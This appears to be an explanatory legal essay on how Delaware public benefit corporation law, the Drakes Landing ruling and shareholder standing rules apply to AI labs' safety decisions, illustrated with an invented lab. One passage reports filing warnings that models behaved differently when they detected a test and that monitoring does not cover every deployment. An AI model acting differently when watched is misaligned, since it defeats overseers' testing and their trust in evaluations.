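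Section 365(b) therefore reaches further than the other safe harbors in Delaware's corporation law, as Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) points out. At an AI lab, it could protect an investor who pressed the board to release a dangerous model, if the directors themselves were informed and disinterested and the decision was not waste. It would equally protect a funder who pressed for a delay that cost other stockholders money.

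### "PBC" enhanced scrutiny

Cook was unwilling to exempt PBC boards from closer review when they hand over control. Delaware judges review such deals more closely because greed and other motives can sway even well-meaning directors and their advisers, and Cook wrote that the "enormous implications" of a change of control remain even when the company is a PBC. He suggested that a modified test, called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, might apply.

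Under ordinary enhanced scrutiny, a judge examines whether the directors chose a reasonable goal and a reasonable way of reaching it. The judge may not simply substitute their own judgment for the board's. In the PBC version Cook sketched, the judge might examine whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness.

He left open whether the test applies at all. Strine wrote in his 2014 article that the business judgment rule would protect a board's good-faith balancing, and that section 365 makes this explicit. If the legislature intended that protection, closer scrutiny would partly defeat it. But Delaware judges apply enhanced scrutiny in certain established situations, including a change of control, and section 365 does not expressly exempt PBCs.

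Cook considered the safe harbor first and stopped there because the stockholders could not get past it, which suggests that the new test would have a modest role. "PBC" enhanced scrutiny would matter only for deciding whether directors were informed, or for directors who had already lost the safe harbor, for example because they had a personal stake in the deal. Cook wrote only that the test "may" apply and that the MPower committee would almost certainly have passed it. Morrison Foerster therefore overstates the ruling when it says a clear lesson of the case is that Delaware courts will be willing to look harder at major PBC deals.

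In a 2014 article that Cook cites, Frederick Alexander and colleagues suggested another approach. A court might require a PBC board to make reasonable efforts to maximize the total value of a sale, and then defer to the directors on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. A judge reviewing the sale of an AI lab could then ask whether the board had tried to get the highest total value before deciding how much to give up for safety, whereas under Cook's approach the judge would ask whether the balance between safety and money was reasonable.

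### What the ruling leaves unsettled

*Drakes Landing* is a poor test of whether directors may give up profit for the public, because nobody in the case claimed that MPower's directors had done so. The stockholders wanted a better deal for their shares, not more loans for students. According to Morrison Foerster, their complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe the company's legal form.

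The committee did not have to show that it had favored the students either. Cook protected its decision even though nobody established that it had discussed them. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* described the result as a transaction that hands control of the company to two hedge funds. The safe harbor does not depend on whether the public gained anything, so it would protect directors who delay a model on the same terms as directors who rush one out.

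Plaintiffs with better facts might get further. If a stockholder obtained board minutes showing that a lab's directors never mentioned the people at risk, and cited them in the original complaint, a judge would have to decide whether directors who skip the balancing can count as informed, a question Cook did not decide. Greco and Guarnera advise companies to record their consideration of each interest in minutes and board materials. That advice may prompt some boards to think about safety when they otherwise would not have. Other boards may just add a standard paragraph about safety to their minutes, and a judge would find it hard to tell which boards had actually considered it.

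Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, so she has reason to welcome that result, but the court's opinion supports her reading.

The opinion comes from a trial court, though, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with it. The losing side in a Delaware civil case generally has 30 days to appeal. Sidley mentioned no appeal in its September 2026 account, and there appears to have been no later ruling on PBC directors' duties by early December. According to Weil, another law firm, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or plan to be soon, but there is little case law on their directors' duties.

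## Which safety decisions would the law protect?

Delaware law would probably protect almost any safety decision by a PBC board that studied the question and had nothing personal to gain from it. It would also protect a decision to accept a safety risk, under nearly the same conditions. No court has yet ruled on such a decision by an AI lab, so the examples here apply the rules to an invented lab, Larkfield PBC, with invented figures.

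Larkfield has a billion shares worth $100 each, annual sales of $20 billion and seven directors. Its charter names the safe development of advanced AI for the good of humanity as its public benefit and includes the usual exculpation clause. Its newest model would help criminals break into hospital networks. A fund that owns 3 percent of the stock, enough to sue, objects to whatever the board decides.

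### Delaying the model

The board holds the model back for six months while engineers fix it, and Larkfield loses $5 billion in revenue. The fund would plead that the directors threw away a quarter of a year's sales over a speculative danger and gave stockholders too little weight. Those complaints are about the result, but the safe harbor in section 365(b) protects informed and disinterested directors whatever the result, as long as some sensible person could have approved the decision. After *Drakes Landing*, the fund must allege facts showing that one of those conditions fails. Its best hope would be to show a sloppy process, for example that the directors voted after a ten-minute talk by one alarmed engineer and never saw a sales forecast.

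The board would answer that it read the test results, heard from the security and sales teams, and asked whether it could safely release the model to a few vetted customers. Companies often delay products to fix security holes, so the board could easily show that a sensible person might approve the delay.

An ordinary company's board would win too, under the business judgment rule, by pointing to the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow an attack on a hospital. The main difference is what the directors can safely put in writing. Suppose the fund finds an email in which one director said she would hold the model back even if doing so never made the company any money. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, Vice Chancellor Laster wrote in a 2023 ruling about McDonald's that bad faith can come from any emotion that leads directors to put their own preferences before the company's welfare,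 and that the motive is irrelevant. At an ordinary company, the fund would quote that passage next to the email. At Larkfield, the patients' safety is one of the interests the directors must weigh, so the email would do little harm unless she had added that she gave stockholders no thought.

Instead of seeking damages, the fund might ask the court to order the model's release. The safe harbor would defeat that request too because, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) points out, directors it protects have not breached their duties.

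MPower's directors were handing over control of their company, while Larkfield's are only postponing a product. The reasoning should still apply to Larkfield, because section 365(a) covers everything a board does. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* reads the decision as confirming that PBC directors have no single duty to maximize stockholder value, "whether in the sale of control context or otherwise".

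### Releasing it anyway

Now suppose the same seven directors read the same reports and vote to release the model at once, because they think $5 billion matters more than the danger to hospitals. The fund would claim that the board sacrificed patients and the public benefit for money, the opposite of its first complaint. The directors would give the same defense as before, that they studied the risk, none of them had a personal stake, and some sensible executives would have made the same choice.

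They could also argue that the release serves humanity because the model would speed up medical research. Murray (2014), in *Social Enterprise Innovation*, an article on Delaware's PBC law, suggests that when a charter's specific benefit conflicts with the general interests of people the company affects, courts may let the specific benefit prevail, since specific terms in a statute usually control general ones. A board could then put humanity's gain from faster research above the harm to hospital patients, although the patients are part of humanity too.

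In *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, the law professor Yosifon (2025) warns against expecting PBCs to be gentler than other companies. He argues that directors of an ordinary company choose how to pursue profit, but PBC directors also choose how much each of their goals matters, and hardly anyone can challenge that choice. He thinks this freedom will encourage boldness. In his example, an AI company formed partly to protect the environment decides that rapid AI development is worth even calamitous local damage from the energy used for training. Yosifon wrote before *Drakes Landing*, and the ruling supports his argument, because Vice Chancellor Cook protected a board without asking whether it had balanced its goals well.

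Yosifon also thinks PBC status could weaken one of the few claims that succeed against ordinary boards. Directors must set up a way to hear about serious problems in the company's core business, and a complete failure to do so is bad faith. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Yosifon writes that PBC directors would seem not to be liable for oversight failures related to balancing, because section 365(c) normally keeps a failure to balance from counting as bad faith.

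That reading could go too far, because directors of ordinary companies also have to monitor dangerous products. A judge could therefore treat a lab's missing safety reports as a separate failure that section 365(c) doesn't cover. If Yosifon is right, though, directors would face less legal risk for a careless release at a PBC than at an ordinary company.

Larkfield's directors must weigh the patients' interests for their own sake, but they could meet that obligation with a serious discussion that changes nothing. Murray still sees value in rules that courts rarely enforce. He cites William Allen, a former head of the Delaware Court of Chancery, who wrote that most people like to think of themselves as moral actors who live up to society's expectations. If that is true of Larkfield's directors, the discussion might change their vote, but the fund could not force them to change it.

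The safe harbor's limits matter more when directors approve a release than when they delay one. The safe harbor covers only their duties to the company and its stockholders, so hospitals might still sue Larkfield itself for negligence. It also would not excuse directors who knowingly broke a law against the release.

### Selling to the lower bidder

Two companies offer to buy Larkfield for cash. One bids $150 a share and plans to close the safety team, while the other bids $130 and promises to keep it. Larkfield's board accepts the $130 bid, which costs stockholders $20 billion.

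PBC status would have mattered little if the board had turned down both offers. The business judgment rule normally protects even an ordinary company's decision not to pursue a merger, as Mondaq (2009) noted in its account of *Gantler v. Stephens*, a Delaware Supreme Court case about a bank that refused to sell itself. PBC status makes the clearest difference once the board has decided to sell for cash, because the Revlon duty would push an ordinary board to accept the $150 bid but does not bind Larkfield's board.

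The fund would therefore have to argue that the public got too little for the $20 billion. *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar hypothetical case. Praise Video, an invented company, makes religious entertainment, and its charter commits it to Mennonite values. Mercer, a Christian publisher owned by a secular media group, offers $50 a share and expects to expand into combat games. New Hope, a bidder partly owned by one of Praise Video's directors, offers $41 and promises to keep the business as it is. The board accepts New Hope's bid without that director voting, which costs stockholders about $9 million.

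Alexander and colleagues thought it nearly impossible for a court to second-guess a trade between money and religious conviction. They thought the promise itself was easier to challenge. New Hope had refused to keep the public benefit in the company's charter. It promised only that the director would become chief executive and would respect the church's values as long as he held the job, and nobody knew how long that would be.

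Larkfield's directors would have the same problem if they relied on the buyer's press release about safety. The fund could plead that they were uninformed because they never checked whether the buyer would have to keep its word. That argument fits *Drakes Landing* better than a complaint about price, since Cook expected plaintiffs to address all three interests. The directors would have a much stronger position if the contract required the buyer to keep Larkfield a PBC and pay for the safety team for ten years, and let a named outsider enforce both promises.

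The directors should also be careful about how they protect the deal. In the Praise Video example, New Hope insists on an option to buy the gaming division, worth $30 million, for $18 million if stockholders reject the merger and another buyer turns up. The option would encourage stockholders to accept a deal they disliked. The *Revlon* judges struck down a similar option, which would have let the favored bidder buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than they were worth. If Larkfield promised its preferred buyer an option to buy its data centers below their value, a judge might see an attempt to pressure stockholders into approving the deal, which the public benefit would not easily excuse.

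### Giving up frontier models for good

In the hardest case, Larkfield's board concludes that nobody can build more capable AI safely and permanently stops developing frontier models, the most advanced systems of their time. The company keeps selling its existing products, but the share price falls from $100 to $20, and stockholders lose $80 billion.

The fund would plead that this is not balancing at all, but Delaware's drafters disagreed about what "balance" requires. The model law that B Lab promoted in other states tells directors to "consider" various interests, and Delaware chose "balance" instead. Murray thought "balance" probably meant giving each interest some weight, while directors told to consider an interest could think about it and then disregard it. He interviewed two members of the committee that drafted the Delaware law. Samuel Nolen thought "balance" set a higher standard,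 while Frederick Alexander, the lead writer of the Praise Video article, thought the difference was minor and said that a balance could leave one interest with negligible weight. Bill Callison, a lawyer outside the committee, thought "balance" was vaguer and harder to use against a board.

Yosifon's view is close to Alexander's. Relying on the Oxford English Dictionary, he argues that to balance things is to judge their relative importance, and that directors do not have to make them equal. Murray adds that if directors must choose between stockholders and the public benefit in the charter, it seems logical to choose the benefit, given the name "public benefit corporation." But the statute does not give the benefit priority.

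On most of these readings, Larkfield's board could give stockholders very little weight, but it could not safely give them none, because the statute lists their financial interests first among the three that directors must balance. Directors who recorded that they gave those interests no weight would be admitting a breach of section 365(a). The board's position would be stronger if it showed that it had looked for a cheaper way to be safe, such as a long pause or licensing its technology to a lab it trusted.

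To win, the fund would still have to overcome the safe harbor. Under its last condition, the fund would argue that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of losing 80 percent of a company's value. Alexander and colleagues asked how a court could make that judgment even about a 20 percent loss. Reasonable people disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so a judge would be reluctant to call either view senseless.

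Cook reads the condition as a test for waste, which makes the outcome harder to predict, because waste involves an exchange and Larkfield has not exchanged anything. The company saves the enormous cost of training new models and keeps a business worth $20 billion, which should be enough to defeat a claim of waste. The board could add that the company received the public benefit its charter was meant to promote. The fund would have a much better case if the directors had deleted the models, dismissed the staff and given the remaining cash to charity. A judge would then have to decide whether a public benefit can count as something the company received.

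Cook's reading also makes the test almost useless against a reckless release. A company that sells a dangerous model always receives something in return, so the release could never be waste, however many people it hurt. At the extremes, his reading protects a board that releases every model more than one that gives up everything for safety. The statute's wording is broader. A judge who asked whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve could reject a release that every competent engineer had opposed. Cook had no reason to consider that difference, because the MPower deal brought in cash and threatened nobody's safety.

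Directors of an ordinary company could stop building frontier models if they honestly believed that the business was losing money or that one disaster would bankrupt it. They could not justify losing $80 billion solely to benefit humanity. PBC directors can at least make that argument, so PBC status helps them a good deal here.

The law would not save the directors' jobs. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, emphasize that stockholders of a PBC elect the board as they do at any other company, so the company's commitment to a social purpose is only as strong as the stockholders'. They give the example of Etsy, an online marketplace that went public as a certified B Corp and planned to become a PBC. After it missed its earnings targets, activist investors forced it to give up both the certification and the plan. Larkfield's investors would be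 far angrier. Unless the company had an unusual way of choosing directors, they could vote in a new board at the next election and restart the research.

### When a director has money elsewhere

These results assume disinterested directors. Suppose one Larkfield director owns $300 million of stock in a rival lab, and a six-month delay at Larkfield would probably raise the value of her stake by $30 million. She would have a personal reason to vote for caution, and the fund would raise that first. A few of the rival's shares in her retirement savings would not matter, because the gain would be too small to sway her.

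Conflicts of interest involving a lab's business partners are subtler. AI labs rent computing power from large cloud companies, some of which also invest in them. Under *Drakes Landing*, a Larkfield director would not have a conflict merely because the company's main supplier owned stock in it and had chosen him. But Cook noted that the MPower stockholders had not alleged that Tilden Park's directors held any position or financial interest in the fund that would give them a conflict. A director who was also a senior executive of the cloud company would hold such a position. He would have reason to favor release if the new model would bring his employer billions in fees, or delay if his employer sold a competing model.

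Section 365(b) protects a director if "such director's decision" meets the conditions, which suggests that a judge should test each director separately. One director's conflict should then leave the other six protected. The outcome could be very different if most of the directors had conflicts. In *Gantler*, stockholders alleged that most of the directors had personal reasons to refuse the merger, such as keeping their jobs or their firms' business with the bank. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply the business judgment rule and let the case go forward. Larkfield's director with the rival's stock should sell it or leave the room before the debate starts, as well as abstain from the vote.

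### What belongs in the minutes

Section 365 does not require a board to keep any record of its balancing, and MPower's committee won without having to produce one. But the fund could demand Larkfield's records before suing, which MPower's stockholders failed to do. If the minutes of the release decision covered revenue in detail and left out hospitals, they would be the fund's best evidence.

Law firms including Akerman and Reed Smith advise PBC boards to document how they balance competing interests. Akerman also urges companies to keep pointing out missing facts whenever stockholders sue without asking for records.

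Useful minutes for Larkfield would record the $5 billion estimate and its source, the test results, who the directors thought would suffer from a release and who from a delay, the alternatives they rejected, and any director's stake in a rival or supplier. A board that chose to release the model would need to record the same information.

Outsiders rarely see this reasoning. Yosifon cites a survey by the law professor Michael Dorff, who read the securities filings of several publicly traded PBCs and found that none gave meaningful details about how its board planned to balance profit and purpose. The statement that a PBC must send its stockholders every two years could reveal more, because it must include the standards the board chose for measuring progress. If Larkfield had told stockholders that it would not release a model that failed a hospital security test, the fund could cite that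 standard against the board if it released one.

A lawyer might therefore advise Larkfield to keep its standards vague. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon found that the purposes in leading PBCs' charters were mostly too vague to be legally significant, and they want the law to require purposes that someone can assess. The fund could hold a lab to a charter that named the security test much more easily than to one that promised to benefit humanity.

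### When the chief executive decides alone

Many product decisions never reach a board. Larkfield's chief executive, for example, might hold the model back on her own authority. The safe harbor in section 365 of the Delaware Code protects "a director of a public benefit corporation", and the section does not mention officers, the senior executives who run a company from day to day.

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler* that officers owe the same duties of care and loyalty as directors (Perkins Coie, 2009). In January 2023, in the first of the two McDonald's rulings, the Court of Chancery added a duty of oversight (Dechert, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues Significant Decision Addressing Fiduciary Duties of Officers*, 2023). An executive who learned that their lab's model endangered hospitals and hid this from the board would probably breach the duty of oversight.

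Officers' protections are less certain than directors'. The trial judge in *Gantler* said that officers get the benefit of the business judgment rule, but he did not need to settle that question to decide the case, as Potter Anderson's *Gantler v. Stephens* (2008) notes. After the McDonald's ruling, the law firm Klehr Harrison still listed business-judgment-style protection for officers among the open questions. Some scholars would hold officers liable for ordinary carelessness, as the law does with other agents, rather than only for gross negligence.

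Like most chief executives, Larkfield's is also a director, so she could argue that section 365(b) covers her decision to delay. The fund would reply that she made the decision as an officer, and that the legislature could easily have included officers in the section. The fund's reading fits the wording better, but section 362(a) requires the whole company to "be managed" in a balanced way, and a judge is unlikely to expect a chief executive to pursue profit alone while her board must balance it against other interests. If section 365(b) did not cover her, she could probably still rely on the business judgment rule and on the business reasons any company could give for a delay.

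Exculpation would help her less than it helps the board. Since 2022, Delaware has let charters exculpate officers, but not in derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. The $5 billion was the company's loss, so a suit over it would normally be derivative.

A chief executive who released the model on her own would have the same gaps in her protection, and the fund could also complain about her bonus if it depended on sales. She could close most of these gaps by telling the directors about the bonus and leaving the vote on the release to them.

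## Who can sue if a lab neglects its public benefit?

The fund in the Larkfield examples could sue because it owned 3 percent of the company. Section 367 of the Delaware Code bars any suit to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The threshold is therefore $2 million at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

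Users, employees and patients of a hacked hospital cannot sue under this section, however badly a decision hurts them. An employee who owns enough stock can sue, but only as a stockholder. The model law that B Lab promoted in other states also lets directors sue and lets a company name other possible plaintiffs in its charter.

Stockholders may pool their shares to reach the threshold. They cannot avoid it by choosing a different kind of lawsuit, although that may once have been possible. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's note on the original statute, describes the threshold as a condition for derivative suits, which left some doubt about whether stockholders suing in their own name had to meet it. In 2020 the legislature extended the threshold to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

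The threshold applies only to balancing claims. Someone with ten shares can sue directors for enriching themselves or knowingly breaking a safety law, because those claims rest on the ordinary duty of loyalty. A stockholder who claims the board gave too little weight to profit must meet the threshold, because that is also a balancing claim.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, the day before they began trading on Nasdaq, and that price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Two percent of that is $30 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as a fully diluted value, which includes shares that employees and others have yet to receive. Section 367 counts only outstanding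 shares, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Listing therefore cut the stake a plaintiff needs by a factor of nearly 15,000. In May 2026, before the listing, private investors valued the company at $965 billion, so a plaintiff would have needed roughly $19 billion of stock, which only a handful of holders can have owned.

The number of shares a plaintiff needs rises as the price falls. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the stock opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $107 by midday, so a plaintiff would have needed about 17,900 shares at the open and 18,700 at midday. If a safety scandal halved the price, a plaintiff would need twice as many shares when a suit might matter most.

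A rich individual can now meet the $2 million threshold alone, and 241 people with 100 shares each can meet it together at the offering price. Constantin reports that, the day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Critics like these could now buy enough shares to meet the threshold and sell them afterward. Some of Anthropic's early employees probably already own that much stock, though unexercised options would not count.

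The right to sue under section 367 doesn't depend on voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's Class N shares carry no votes and belong mainly to strategic business partners. Those partners can still sue if they hold enough stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, may not be able to sue. Its special stock has no economic rights and so no obvious market value. Unless that stock made up 2 percent of all shares, the trustees could not use section 367 to defend the public benefit and would have to rely on their power to replace directors.

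OpenAI is not listed, so the 2 percent rule still applies there in full. It had announced no plans for a share offering when Anthropic priced its own, according to Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, which already put the 2 percent threshold at $10 billion. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), and Microsoft held about 27 percent after the 2025 reorganization, so both clear the threshold. An employee with $2 million of OpenAI stock cannot sue over the balancing requirement unless far larger shareholders join the suit.

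### Getting a case before a judge

A shareholder who owns enough stock to sue under section 367 must also meet the usual rules for derivative suits. Under section 327, the plaintiff must have owned stock when the board made the challenged decision. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading cannot bring a derivative suit over a model the company released in October, before trading began. Delaware courts also expect the plaintiff to keep some stock until the case ends.

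The board normally decides whether to pursue a claim that belongs to the company. The plaintiff must therefore ask the board to sue or explain in detail why asking would be pointless. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to consider the directors one by one. A director cannot judge the request fairly if they gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depend on someone in either position. To sue without asking the board, the plaintiff has to disqualify at least half the directors.

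That is very hard in a balancing case. Under section 365(c), the exculpation clause normally covers a failure to balance, and a claim covered by that clause does not create a substantial likelihood of liability. Directors who ignored the public benefit but had nothing to gain from doing so could therefore keep control of the lawsuit against themselves and decide not to pursue it.

Stockholders could try to avoid this problem by suing in their own names. Delaware judges decide whether that is allowed by asking who was harmed and who would benefit from the remedy. When a lab releases a dangerous model, the harm falls on outsiders, and the stockholders may have profited. A plaintiff would have to argue that the law entitles every stockholder to a board that does the required balancing, and that the directors violated that right. Section 367 mentions "individual" actions, which suggests the legislature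 thought some such suits were possible, but no court appears to have decided whether they are.

### The right to see the company's records

The plaintiff also needs evidence from inside the company. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook faulted MPower's stockholders for never asking for any. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder, even one with a single share, inspect certain records for a proper purpose. If the purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, the stockholder must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which means some evidence but not proof.

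The purpose must also relate to the person's interest as a stockholder. In 1969 Charles Pillsbury, who opposed the Vietnam War, bought 100 shares of Honeywell, a Delaware company that made fragmentation bombs, and asked for its stockholder list and weapons records. The Minnesota Supreme Court turned him down in 1971 because he was interested in the war and not in his investment. A PBC stockholder who asked about safety would have a better argument, since the public benefit is part of what the directors owe stockholders. A stockholder who wanted records only to bring a balancing suit might still lose if their stake was too small to sue under section 367.

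Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025, in the same act that amended section 144. Stockholders can now generally get only formal documents, such as the charter, board minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. Judges had previously been willing to order more. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder access to emails because the company had conducted the relevant business informally. A stockholder who wants other records must now show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If a company has no minutes, the court may order the closest equivalent.

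At Larkfield, the fund would probably have to file its complaint without seeing the director's email about holding the model back. It would see the hospital test results only if someone had sent them to the board. If the board had never asked for safety reports, it would have few documents to hand over, but that lack of records would suggest that the directors had not informed themselves.

Even under the new limits, the MPower stockholders who sued in August 2025 could still have asked for the special committee's minutes and the papers it received. Those records should have shown whether the members discussed students.

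### What a judge could order

A plaintiff who got this far would still have to defeat the safe harbor, which protects informed and disinterested directors. Even if a plaintiff did so with minutes proving that the board had released the hospital model without discussing its risks, the directors would normally pay no damages, because of the exculpation clause and section 365(c). Damages would be an odd remedy anyway, since the release made money for the company.

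The judge could declare that the directors had breached their duty, order them to consider the matter properly, or block the release until they did. None of these orders would require the board to reach a particular decision. The board could study the hospital risk for a week and then release the model again, this time protected by the safe harbor.

Blocking a release is difficult. To get an urgent order, a plaintiff must show that the suit has a reasonable probability of success, that the release would cause harm a later judgment could not repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm to the company from waiting. Injuries to patients are irreparable, but the plaintiff is suing as a stockholder, so a judge may ask how the release would harm stockholders. The plaintiff would also have to learn about the release in advance.

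Courts can also be slow. The MPower case was dismissed after almost a year, and a frontier lab can release several models in that time.

These suits are also hard to fund. Lawyers for stockholders usually work for a share of what they recover, and a balancing suit would recover nothing. Delaware judges can make a company pay the lawyers if a suit benefited the company or its stockholders, but it isn't clear that protecting outsiders would qualify. The plaintiff would probably have to believe in the case enough to pay for it.

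### The report to stockholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years, which is supposed to give them some of the information they need. But the board judges the company's progress by standards it picked itself. Nobody outside the company has to check the statement, and the company does not have to file it with the state.

A lab could therefore measure its safety work by the number of papers it published and leave out how often its models misbehaved. The statute does require "objective factual information", but only about the standards the board chose. Ortutay reports that experts see the same weakness in Anthropic's arrangements, which give the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

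Akin Gump noted in 2013 that other states typically required an annual report and made it public. In Delaware, the statement goes to stockholders, and outsiders may never see it. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company like OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little. A stock market listing makes secrecy less practical, because anyone can buy one Anthropic share and receive the statement. Anthropic has published its *Public Benefit Report* anyway.

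The $2 million threshold should not apply to a stockholder who sues to get the statement, since section 367 covers only suits to enforce section 365(a). A stockholder with one share could probably ask a judge to make a company send an overdue statement. A deliberately false statement would be more serious, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Malone v. Brincat* (1998) that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information breach their fiduciary duties if this harms the company or a stockholder. The safe harbor would do little to protect those directors, because it covers decisions that balance interests, not lies to stockholders.

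### Other laws that could reach a lab

Under section 284 of the corporation law, the Delaware attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. Judges regard revocation as a penalty for serious and persistent wrongdoing, so a board that struck a poor balance between safety and profit would face little risk of it. A company that called itself a PBC for years without pursuing any public benefit might be a better target, but no attorney general appears to have brought such a case.

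Revocation would also be a crude way to make AI safer, because somebody would have to wind up the business and sell its assets, and the buyer of a dangerous model might be less careful than the lab was. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have more practical influence over OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls the company and it made agreements with both.

Stockholders have a stronger claim under securities law if a lab has misled them about safety, and they don't need to own $2 million of stock to bring it. Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can sue over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. People who bought later have to show intent or recklessness.

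Anthropic has made specific, testable statements. Gadinis (2026) points out that its filing opens with a letter from the founders, who write that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue". Investors could sue if that account were false. They would have more trouble suing over a phrase like "responsible development", because judges usually dismiss lawsuits over vague aspirations.

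The warnings in the filing also protect the company. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Gadinis mentions warnings that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that the company's monitoring does not cover every deployment. Investors who have read these warnings cannot easily complain that Anthropic hid these risks.

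A risk warning doesn't protect a company that describes something as a possibility after it has happened. Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that exposed users' data, and its parent, Alphabet, told investors soon afterward that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. A lab that learned of a dangerous failure and kept warning investors only that one could occur would face the same claim.

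These suits punish labs for being dishonest about safety, not for neglecting it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Much of that imbalance comes from securities law, which is meant to protect people who buy and sell stock. Investors can recover only if they lost money, so a lab that broke a safety promise would owe them nothing if its share price rose. To avoid such suits, a cautious lawyer might also tell the company to make fewer promises.

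Consumer protection law covers private companies like OpenAI as fully as listed ones, and enforcing it doesn't depend on the share price or require officials to own stock. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims and unfair practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. A practice can be unfair even if the company never promised anything, as long as it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

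The FTC's orders often last 20 years and can require outside assessments, which would constrain a lab more than a judge's instruction to balance competing interests again. The law would fit a lab that told customers it had tested a chatbot for risks to teenagers when it had not. It would be harder to apply if criminals used the lab's model to attack a hospital, because the patients harmed never dealt with the lab. An ordinary company would face the same rules, so PBC status adds little except more public statements for officials to check.

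Injured people can sue for their own losses as well. OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, according to Fortune (2026). The plaintiffs don't need to own stock or rely on a stated public benefit, because they are suing under ordinary injury law. If they win, directors at every lab will also have a financial reason to be careful.

### Suits that have tried to enforce a mission

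No court appears to have ordered a Delaware PBC to give its public benefit more weight. *Drakes Landing* came closest to testing this, though it was really a dispute about money. The plaintiffs owned nearly 30 percent of MPower's common stock, about fifteen times what section 367 required, but they sued over dilution and lost.

Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it and accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose to make money. Fortune reports that a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. He relied on OpenAI's origins as a charity and did not sue as a PBC stockholder, so the verdict is of little help in interpreting section 367.

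When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2022, that board sued Unilever to stop it from handing the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling in the occupied West Bank. The judge refused to block the deal because the board had not shown irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December. The merger agreement had at least given the board a right to sue that did not depend on how much stock it owned. Fortune describes a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, that uses Ben & Jerry's as a warning for AI labs.

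### Would these plaintiffs want more safety?

Most people who can meet the ownership threshold bought the stock to make money. Ortutay reports that shareholders generally don't favor the PBC form, because it gives the board more power at their expense. A fund that thinks this way is more likely to object to a six-month delay than to a hasty release, and section 367 lets it sue over either.

Anthropic's business partners Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in a private sale alongside the offering, according to Constantin. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it gains when labs grow quickly. Alphabet and Microsoft sell computing power but also develop competing AI systems, and could profit from a delay at Anthropic. Section 367 does not bar plaintiffs because of their motives. In a derivative suit, though, a judge can reject a plaintiff who would not fairly represent the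 other stockholders, and a rival would be an obvious candidate for rejection.

The OpenAI Foundation is different because it has a charitable mission as well as a large stake. But it can already appoint and remove the PBC's directors, so it would have little reason to sue them. Many of its own directors also sit on the PBC's board, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

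Pension funds and index funds own shares in most large companies, so an AI disaster that damaged the wider economy would hurt them even if one lab profited. The stockholder in *McRitchie* made that argument against Meta, an ordinary company, and lost. At a PBC, the same investor could point to the people the company materially affects. But large funds seldom bring such suits, and they have easier ways to pressure a board.

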